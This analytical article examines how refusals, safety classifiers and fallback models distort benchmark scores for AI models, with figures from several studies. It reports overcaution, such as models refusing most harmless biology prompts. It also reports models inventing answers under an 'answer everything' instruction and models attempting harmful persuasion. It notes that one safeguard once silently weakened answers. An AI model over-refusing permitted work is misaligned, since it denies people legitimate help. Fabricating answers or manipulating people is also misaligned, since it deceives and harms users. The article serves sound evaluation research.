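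The study's statistics also make the results look more precise than they are. Each average covers 873 results, which come from 291 tasks that each model attempted three times. The three attempts tended to agree, so they contain less information than 873 separate tasks would, but Kumar tested significance as if they were independent. The largest drops are big enough for this not to matter. However, the drop for Gemma 3 27B with the harmless message has a p-value of 0.015, which, even without correcting for the repeated attempts, misses the stricter threshold of 0.0045 that Kumar applied to the results with the threat. By that threshold, the instruction alone significantly hurt seven models, not the eight that Kumar counts.

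With those corrections, the experiment supports the narrower finding that an instruction to answer everything can lead models to invent answers where they would otherwise have correctly abstained, and that the size of this effect varies greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy without the instruction but were 25 points apart with it. A researcher who used such an instruction to get a full set of answers from both might report a large difference in knowledge when the models differed mainly in how far they obeyed the instruction.

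On the ambiguous tasks, the instruction and threat together lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by about 14 points and Sonnet 4.6's by about 20, although Kumar calls both models immune. Those tasks make up only 11% of the total, so the losses barely show in the overall averages. Kumar attributes the immunity to Anthropic's training, but a comparison of finished products can't isolate training as the cause, and Kumar acknowledges that the experiment doesn't explain why the Claude models resisted the instruction on the other tasks.

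## Capability scores when safeguards block the questions

In the factual tests, refusals usually came from the model that received the question. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, a separate program often determined first whether the model could answer. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Fable 5 adds classifiers, programs that screen requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building or copying AI models. When a classifier blocks a question, the evaluator doesn't learn whether Fable 5 could have answered it, and a different model may answer instead.

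### What happens to a blocked question

If a tester asks Fable 5 a graduate-level question about how a virus enters a cell and a classifier flags it as biology, the result depends on how the tester is using the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. Anthropic turns this switching on by default, and if a user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation. Through the developer interface, the tester gets a refusal unless they set up a fallback in their script beforehand.

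An answer from the fallback model can look like any other. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which model had answered. For the developer interface, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a field that names the model that answered and a marker that shows where one model took over from another. But once a conversation has fallen back, later requests can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies have no marker because no model declined the requests, so a script that checked only for markers would wrongly attribute them to Fable.

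A test without a fallback can mislead too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a program for testing models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task normally goes on to scoring and typically gets a zero, "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Inspect can report an error instead, but only if the user turns that option on. Its automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own interface. If a researcher runs the same script on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting, so a question that Opus might have answered correctly gets a zero.

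One safeguard originally made Fable less effective at developing advanced language models while still letting it respond, with no visible sign that it was active. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later revised the system card to describe a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model instead. Before the change, someone testing Fable's skill at this kind of work could have received an answer to every question without knowing that Anthropic had deliberately weakened some of the answers.

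### How evaluators scored the blocked questions

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the combination of Fable and Opus 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, which covers ten benchmarks. That put the combination first, about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another developer. Opus replaced Fable on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. It did so on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but on only 2% of GDPval-AA, which tests real-world work tasks.

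If f is the share of questions that the safeguards block, then

combined score = (1 − f) × Fable's score on the questions it answered + f × Opus's score on the blocked questions

The combination of Fable and Opus got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Opus alone got a little under 46%. If Opus answered the blocked 9% of questions at its usual accuracy, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting the blocked questions as failures would then have left Fable with about 49%, still the highest score. In the worst case for Fable, where Opus got every blocked question right, Fable's score would have been 44%, slightly below Opus's.

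The formula also benefits developers that have a good second model. Two equally capable models with equally strict safeguards could get different combined scores because one has a better fallback.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable both with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) ranks it first on the company's main index with the fallback, at 75.15%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered that score only slightly, to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

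The safeguards caused that fall, not wrong answers. The gap of 37.6 points consists of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus got right, so Fable itself answered at most 62.4% of the test. Since it got 55.56% of the test right, its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. Its 94th place therefore greatly understates its scientific knowledge, but a chemist who planned to use Fable without a fallback would still have good reason to worry about blocked questions.

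Vals AI's figures for the next version, released in September, allow a third score to be calculated for only the tasks that Fable did alone. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

| Test | Tasks with a fallback | Score on tasks Fable did alone | Combined score | Score with fallback tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 86.5% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
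| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 41.8% | 22.9% | 10.7% |

On SRE Bench, the highest of these scores is about four times the lowest, although they all come from the same run.

It's harder to tell whether the safeguards became less intrusive overall. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. The 8% figure for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, so the two numbers don't show that blocking fell by half.

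### Whether the unblocked tasks are easier

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, at or near the top when Opus answered the rest, and much lower when refusals counted as failures. But the only scores the paper gives for tasks Fable did alone come from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where Fable scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on projects that professionals had already completed, in 55 fields. Each agent works on a virtual computer, often switching between desktop programs and typed commands, and a script checks the result against an expert's reference or a scoring guide. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Across all the tasks, Fable and Opus together passed 22.0%, and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

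The comparison suggests that the 23.8% covers the same tasks that Fable did alone. If so, GPT-5.5 did no better on those tasks than on the whole benchmark, so there is no sign that the safeguards left Fable with the easy ones. The small gap between Fable and GPT-5.5 may come from the software they ran in rather than the models, because Fable ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex.

The figures for this benchmark are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks and that the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus was 17.6%. Combining 65% of tasks at 22.8% with 35% at 17.6% gives an overall pass rate of 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. A total of 22.0% would mean that Opus took over only about 15% of the tasks, so either the 35% counts something else or one of the figures is wrong.

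On SRE Bench, the difference between blocked and unblocked tasks was much larger. The pass rate was 42% on tasks Fable 5.1 did alone and 16% on tasks where a fallback model took over. The blocked tasks may have been harder, but the fallback models may also be worse at this kind of work or lose progress in the handover. Running Opus alone on both groups would help separate these explanations. If Opus also did much better on the unblocked tasks, those tasks were probably easier.

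Long tasks are especially likely to be excluded because classifiers have more chances to block them. If each step has an independent 1% chance of triggering a classifier, a ten-step task has a 90% chance of finishing without a block, but a 100-step task has only a 37% chance. Keeping only the unblocked tasks would therefore favor short ones, which are often easier.

The selection could also lower Fable's score. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's own biology tests, the majority of refusals came after Fable had started its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. A model that gets stuck at the beginning may never open the data file that triggers a classifier, so dropping the blocked tasks could remove promising attempts and keep early failures.

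Comparing every model on only the tasks that Fable did alone would give them all the same test, but it would leave out most of the biology and cybersecurity tasks.

### Blank answers in a literary test

Safeguards can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with science or hacking. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked each of 17 models 236 questions about language and literature. Human experts scored each answer from 0 to 2, with 0 for a blank. Of the 4,012 answers, 41 were blank, including six from Fable 5.

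Fable returned no text in three attempts at each of those six questions, and the records don't show why. One question contained a passage from Kant with the word "genome" inserted, which might have set off a biology classifier. Another asked for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous", and it's much harder to guess why a classifier would have blocked that one.

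Foster and colleagues also sent each model 2,131 reworded versions of the questions. Fable failed to answer 47 of them, and the logs recorded content filtering every time. Filtering is therefore a likely cause of the original six blanks too, but the researchers could not confirm it.

Scoring Fable's six blank responses as zero made little difference to its position. Fable came first on the main set of questions with 72.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came second with 64.4%. Full marks on all six blanks would have added less than 3 points to Fable's score. When the researchers counted only the 187 questions in that set for which every model had returned text, Fable's score rose to 73.5% and Gemini's fell to 63.4%.

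The same rule reversed a comparison involving another model. Ministral 3 14B Reasoning returned no readable text for 757 of the reworded questions, apparently because of a technical fault. When these counted as zeros, it scored 19.3% from an AI judge, compared with 27.9% for its sister model, Ministral 3 14B Instruct. Foster and colleagues then left out the failures and compared the two on the 199 original questions for which the Reasoning model had at least one readable answer. The Reasoning model scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%. The models' ranking on analyzing language therefore depended on how the researchers treated a fault unrelated to that skill.

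Human graders received written refusals like any other answer. One question rested on a misreading of a folk song's metaphor and asked the model to recommend lewd anime. Two Llama models and GPT-OSS 120B refused without discussing the metaphor. A Qwen model also declined to make recommendations, but it explained the metaphor, which was part of the analysis the question tested. Llama 3.1 8B also refused a grammar question about the phrase "in sexless marriages".

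As a check, Foster and colleagues removed these two questions and those with blanks, and the top three models stayed in the same order. They kept a question about a Hamlet soliloquy rewritten as a chatbot's reply, which GPT-5.6 Sol had answered with crisis advice. Removing it could not have changed the ranking, because all 17 models scored zero on it.

### A test that the evaluator withheld

Fable 5 was also missing from one set of results in June, though it had not refused anything. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, decided not to give it the private puzzles used for verified scores. Anthropic required all Fable users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, but ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to keep no data. The puzzles are supposed to be new to the models, and a leak could spoil them.

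We therefore can't tell from the missing score how well Fable would have done on the puzzles or whether the safeguards would have blocked any of them. A results table should label it "not tested", since a dash could be mistaken for a refusal. Fable evidently got a score on one of the tests later, because the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the models on ARC-AGI-3.

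### Scores for buyers, scientists and risk assessors

The combined score is the right one for a buyer who will use the fallback, and the score that counts blocked tasks as failures is better for one who won't. Either way, results on work like the buyer's own are more useful than the overall average. Counting fallback tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Vals AI's legal research test by only about one point, so a law firm could largely ignore the safeguards. A biology lab could not, and it might prefer Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, that model does not fall back on biology questions because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that area.

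The test date also matters to buyers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. It still ranked first, but its score was about 10 points lower than in June.

A scientist measuring Fable's ability would ideally test the same model without classifiers. Anthropic's results, reproduced in R&D World (2026), come close to this because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, with Opus handling blocked requests, scored 84.3%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer, both scored 85.0%. The 3.7-point gap on Terminal-Bench is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the safeguards lowered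 the score there, apart from chance variation between runs.

The gap also affects the comparison with GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench. Fable led it by about 1 point, but Mythos led it by more than 4. Independent evaluators could not check the Mythos result because Anthropic had not released the model publicly. Their best available measure of ability was Fable's score on the tasks it did alone, compared with other models' scores on the same tasks.

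Testing a model with its safeguards on can lead a risk assessor to underestimate the danger it poses. A model that refuses every question about making a virus more harmful scores zero, the same as a model that knows nothing about viruses. But the model that refuses may know a great deal, and someone who gets around its safeguards could learn it. Developers therefore test dangerous capabilities with safeguards reduced or removed, to estimate what a determined attacker could get. They can then test the safeguards separately.

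In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model without safeguards was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two performed about equally. A reader who saw only the second result could have missed that the new model had become better at hacking.

A model that has learned to refuse will still do so when the classifiers are off, so developers can test a "helpful-only" variant, trained to help with requests that the released model would decline. Anthropic used one to test how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The variant scored within the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets.

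A helpful-only variant differs slightly from the model that the public uses. This matters less to a risk assessor, who wants to know the most that the model could do if its refusals failed. But if the extra training made the variant less capable, or didn't fully stop it from holding back, its score would be too low and the assessor would underestimate the risk.

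## Safety tests in which declining is the result

Researchers who test safeguards want to know how often a model refuses, so they count a refusal as a result rather than as missing data. They can still misinterpret the refusal rate. A high rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since a model that refuses every request would have the highest rate possible. The refusals may also come from a filter in front of the model rather than from the model itself.

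### The same task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 biology prompts, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task and differ only in the target protein and its risk level. The harmless version involves a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Because the task is the same, a model that answers the harmless version but refuses the dual-use one is probably reacting to the risk.

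Each model received every prompt five times, and three AI judges classified the replies. The refusal rate is the share of replies in which the model declined outright or answered a different or narrower request. It ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

A reader who equated refusal with safety would put Kimi first, but Kimi also refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore use Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that subtracts false alarms from correct detections:

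J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Suppose a model gets 100 of each. If it refuses 95 risky prompts and 90 harmless ones, its J is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A model that refuses 80 risky prompts and 5 harmless ones has a J of 0.75, although it refuses less than half as often overall. Refusing everything and refusing nothing both give a J of zero.

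| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100.0% | 74.6% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
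| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J of all 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 depends on a value judgment, because J gives equal weight to refusing harmless prompts and answering risky ones. Grok answered or partly answered about 18% of the dual-use prompts, and Sonnet answered none. Sonnet scores higher than Grok if answering a risky prompt is counted as more than about 1.6 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

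Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had a J of about 0.67, but J fell to 0.23 in version 4.7. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them harmless, and answered none that version 4.6 had usually refused. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so version 4.7 could not have refused more of them.

Weidener and colleagues call this "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". The calibration regression is well supported for these prompts. It is less certain that safety did not improve, because the study did not include disguised requests or jailbreaks, and a stricter system might do better on those.

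### Which prompts deserve a refusal

J counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because these prompts describe ordinary research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be the start of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate justified refusals from excessive ones without expert judgment of each prompt.

They also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no protective purpose, which any careful model should refuse, and kept the texts private. Seven models, including the four Claude models and Grok, refused them in all 75 attempts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once.

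Calculating J with these 15 prompts instead of the dual-use ones changes the ranking considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from 0.13 to 0.92, second only to Grok at 0.97. Gemini evidently recognizes an openly harmful request but helps, at least in part, with most research on dangerous pathogens. Whether that is good judgment depends on one's view of the research.

GPT-5.4 Mini changes in the opposite direction, from 0.38 to 0.06, because it refused 42% of the dual-use prompts and only 11% of the openly harmful ones. The scoring may explain part of this odd result. AI judges classified the dual-use replies, but a program searched the other replies for refusal phrases, and it could miss cases where a model answered a different question without saying so. GPT-5.4 Mini did this on 15% of dual-use prompts. It refused another 27% outright, which is still more than 11%, so the scoring probably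 doesn't explain the whole difference.

Refusal rates also varied by type of task. With harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. The researchers included programming tasks as a negative control, expecting almost no refusals at any risk level. The models refused 27% of the harmless programming tasks and all of the dual-use ones, which suggests that they were reacting to biology in general, not only to protein design. A benchmark with more enzyme tasks or fewer programming tasks would have given these models a different overall refusal rate.

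### Comparing services as well as models

Weidener and colleagues reached all four Claude models through Anthropic's developer interface and the other models through a reseller or Amazon's cloud. The access path is a confound because a filter along the way can refuse a request before it reaches the model.

Of the 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's interface, 99.8% had the same reason code, "safety_policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows partly from how the refusals were labeled. The code is the study's own label, and filtered replies received it automatically without going to the judges.

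There is better evidence that a filter produced much of the refusal. Every Claude refusal of the 15 openly harmful prompts came as a filter block. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also had almost identical refusal rates at each risk level (32–33%, about 92% and 100%), as expected if they shared a filter. The jump in Opus 4.7's refusals could come from a stricter filter, a change in the model, or both.

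The study's main comparison between developers uses an odds ratio. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies, so a refusal rate of 80% means odds of 4. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's Claude models as for the rest. But the Claude models refused only roughly four times as often, declining about 79% of prompts compared with about 18% for the others.

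The odds ratio has two very different 95% confidence intervals:

| How the analysis groups replies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| By prompt | 14.58 to 30.34 |
| By model | 5.70 to 77.55 |

Grouping by prompt accounts for the fact that replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. But it treats a model's replies to different prompts as largely separate evidence about the developer, which makes the estimate look precise. Grouping by model accounts for the fact that a model that refuses one prompt is more likely to refuse the next. The analysis covered 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, and sending more prompts would not have increased the number of models.

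The wider interval is better for a claim about developers, but it may still be too narrow. If a shared filter did most of the refusing, the four Claude models are closer to one observation than to four. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size reflects Anthropic's service in May 2026, not the judgment of its models.

Weidener and colleagues also sent 36 of the prompts to five models under four different system instructions. Amazon Nova Pro refused no prompts under three of the instructions and 86.7% under the fourth, which told it to refuse when in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94% and 100% under all four, and both Claude models tested refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the instructions. The researchers interpret this stability as a sign that a filter acts on requests before they reach the model.

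Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 42% to 62% when the instructions described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher. This result fits less well with a filter as the explanation, because a filter that looked only at the user's request would not have reacted to that description.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) counts blocks by the provider separately from refusals by the model. In one of its studies, Anthropic's service blocked all 47 of the higher-risk biology items and 27 of the 47 matched harmless ones. The counts were the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests a shared filter. No higher-risk item reached either model, so the study can't show how the models would have responded to those items. The providers of Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini blocked nothing, so any refusals came from the models.

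*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports refusals by the model and blocks by the provider separately, as shares of the same total, so a reader can add them up. Li and colleagues excluded filter blocks, about 2% of their replies, because they were studying how models word a refusal and a block contains none of the model's words. A study of what users experience should count the blocks, since a user gets no answer either way.

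The way a model is accessed can also change other protective behavior. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested four models through developer interfaces and consumer products. None of them showed what the study calls safety confirmation in 30 responses through the developer interfaces, but all four did in at least one consumer setting. Researchers can't easily tell how much of a difference like this comes from the product, because companies rarely disclose exactly which version of a model a product uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) had to match each chat product with the closest model available to developers, and it doesn't attribute the differences it found to any single part of the product.

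Services also change over time. *BioTIER* (2026) has one set of biology prompts that models should refuse and another that they should answer. To check for changes, it tested four leading models in May and again in July with identical prompts and grading.

### Partial compliance

A yes/no measure of refusal can't record that a reply gave only part of what the user asked for. RefusalBench counted a reply as partial compliance if it addressed the task but left out substantial parts and added explicit caveats. About 16% of all replies fit this definition. Counting them separately makes the clearest difference for two models that refused dual-use prompts at similar rates.

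| Model | Refused | Partly complied | Fully complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 14.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17.0% | 64.3% | 16.2% |

The few remaining replies were off-topic, cut off or empty. The two models' refusal rates differ by only 3 percentage points, but MiniMax gave a full answer four times as often. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt, but it withheld something in 36% of its replies. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10%.

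Partial compliance isn't necessarily safer than full compliance. A partial reply could contain a complete method with a warning attached, or only harmless background. Weidener and colleagues have not yet coded the content of these replies, so their figures don't show how much help the replies gave. Across the nine models, only about a third of the partial replies had a safety-related reason code, so many of the omissions may have had other causes.

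The judges can also create or hide refusals. In the test with different system instructions, one judge gave the label "non-responsive" to 58% of the replies it saw, although many were long technical answers. The researchers did not count non-responsive replies as refusals, and DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without any system instructions was 15%. Counting them would have raised it to 93%. The problem was smaller for Li and colleagues, whose judge refused to classify 0.5% of the responses.

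### Attempts to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, developed a test of whether models will try to talk people into harmful beliefs and acts. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which covers 600 topics. Some are harmless, some are controversial or conspiratorial, and 100 are plainly harmful, such as recruiting for terrorism. Researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user, played by another model, who initially disagrees.

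Another AI model then decides whether each message is an attempt, meaning any content that appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeds. A message can be an attempt, a refusal, or neither. The third category matters for models such as Qwen3-32B, which often responded to harmful topics without refusing or arguing for them. In one conversation, it was supposed to defend deceiving minors online but instead discussed how the police use fake profiles to catch offenders. Counting only refusals would have classified that reply as cooperation.

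The test also showed a gap in safeguards that ordinary refusal tests can miss. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics, but it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that GPT and Claude improved and Gemini got worse.

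Gemini's result depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Its attempt rate fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which described the exercise as a research study. The reasoning setting had a larger effect. Gemini made attempts on about 90% of topics at the low setting and 25% at the high one. The 25% rate is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%, so the claim that Gemini became worse holds only for some settings. Gemini still made far more attempts than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed near zero at every reasoning level.

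### Willingness and skill

An attempt rate measures willingness but does not measure skill, because a clumsy argument counts as much as a brilliant one. Kowal and colleagues chose this measure because they could not ethically test whether such arguments work on real people. They also found that the AI grader was bad at judging an argument's strength. When they told GPT-4o to write at a given intensity on a 100-level scale, the grader identified the right level about 2% of the time.

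Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's willingness to manipulate separately from its skill at it. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found the model more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but saw no evidence that it was more effective. They point out that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, but that there were too few data points for the increase to be statistically significant. Google's result therefore leaves open whether the model's skill had improved.

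If a study of persuasive skill drops refusals, its scores don't reflect how often each model accepts harmful requests. A model that accepts only a few but usually succeeds can outscore one that accepts nearly all of them and persuades far more people overall.

In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the 472 unethical persuasion tasks, more than any of the other seven models. On the tasks it accepted, it scored 3.78 out of 5 for effectiveness, ahead of GPT-4o at 3.67 and two smaller models. The scores cover different sets of tasks because the models refused different ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it may have favored its own style. Its 0.11-point lead over GPT-4o is too small to show that it was the better persuader.

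Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models, first scoring refusals as zero and then leaving them out. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five reliable tests of honest persuasion, and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one manipulation test, a game in which the model tries to trick another model into saying a secret word, Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero because it refused every round.

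The average correlation between the models' rankings on the eight reliable tests was 0.25 when refusals were scored as zero and 0.34 when they were left out. The rankings were therefore somewhat more similar without refusals, but they still mostly differed.

These figures count only open refusals, but models can also decline less openly. In another of the tests, the model had to write a paragraph to convince another model of a false factual claim. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When Dementaviciute and colleagues kept only the paragraphs that supported the claim, Sol convinced the other model 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all the models. With every paragraph included, models that declined more often generally scored lower, which means that much of what looked like weak persuasion was unwillingness.

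The 91% may overstate Sol's skill, since Sol might have supported mainly the claims that were easiest to believe. All 15 models received the same 120 questions with the same 11 persuasion strategies, so the researchers could check this by comparing Sol with each other model on only the cases where both supported the false claim.
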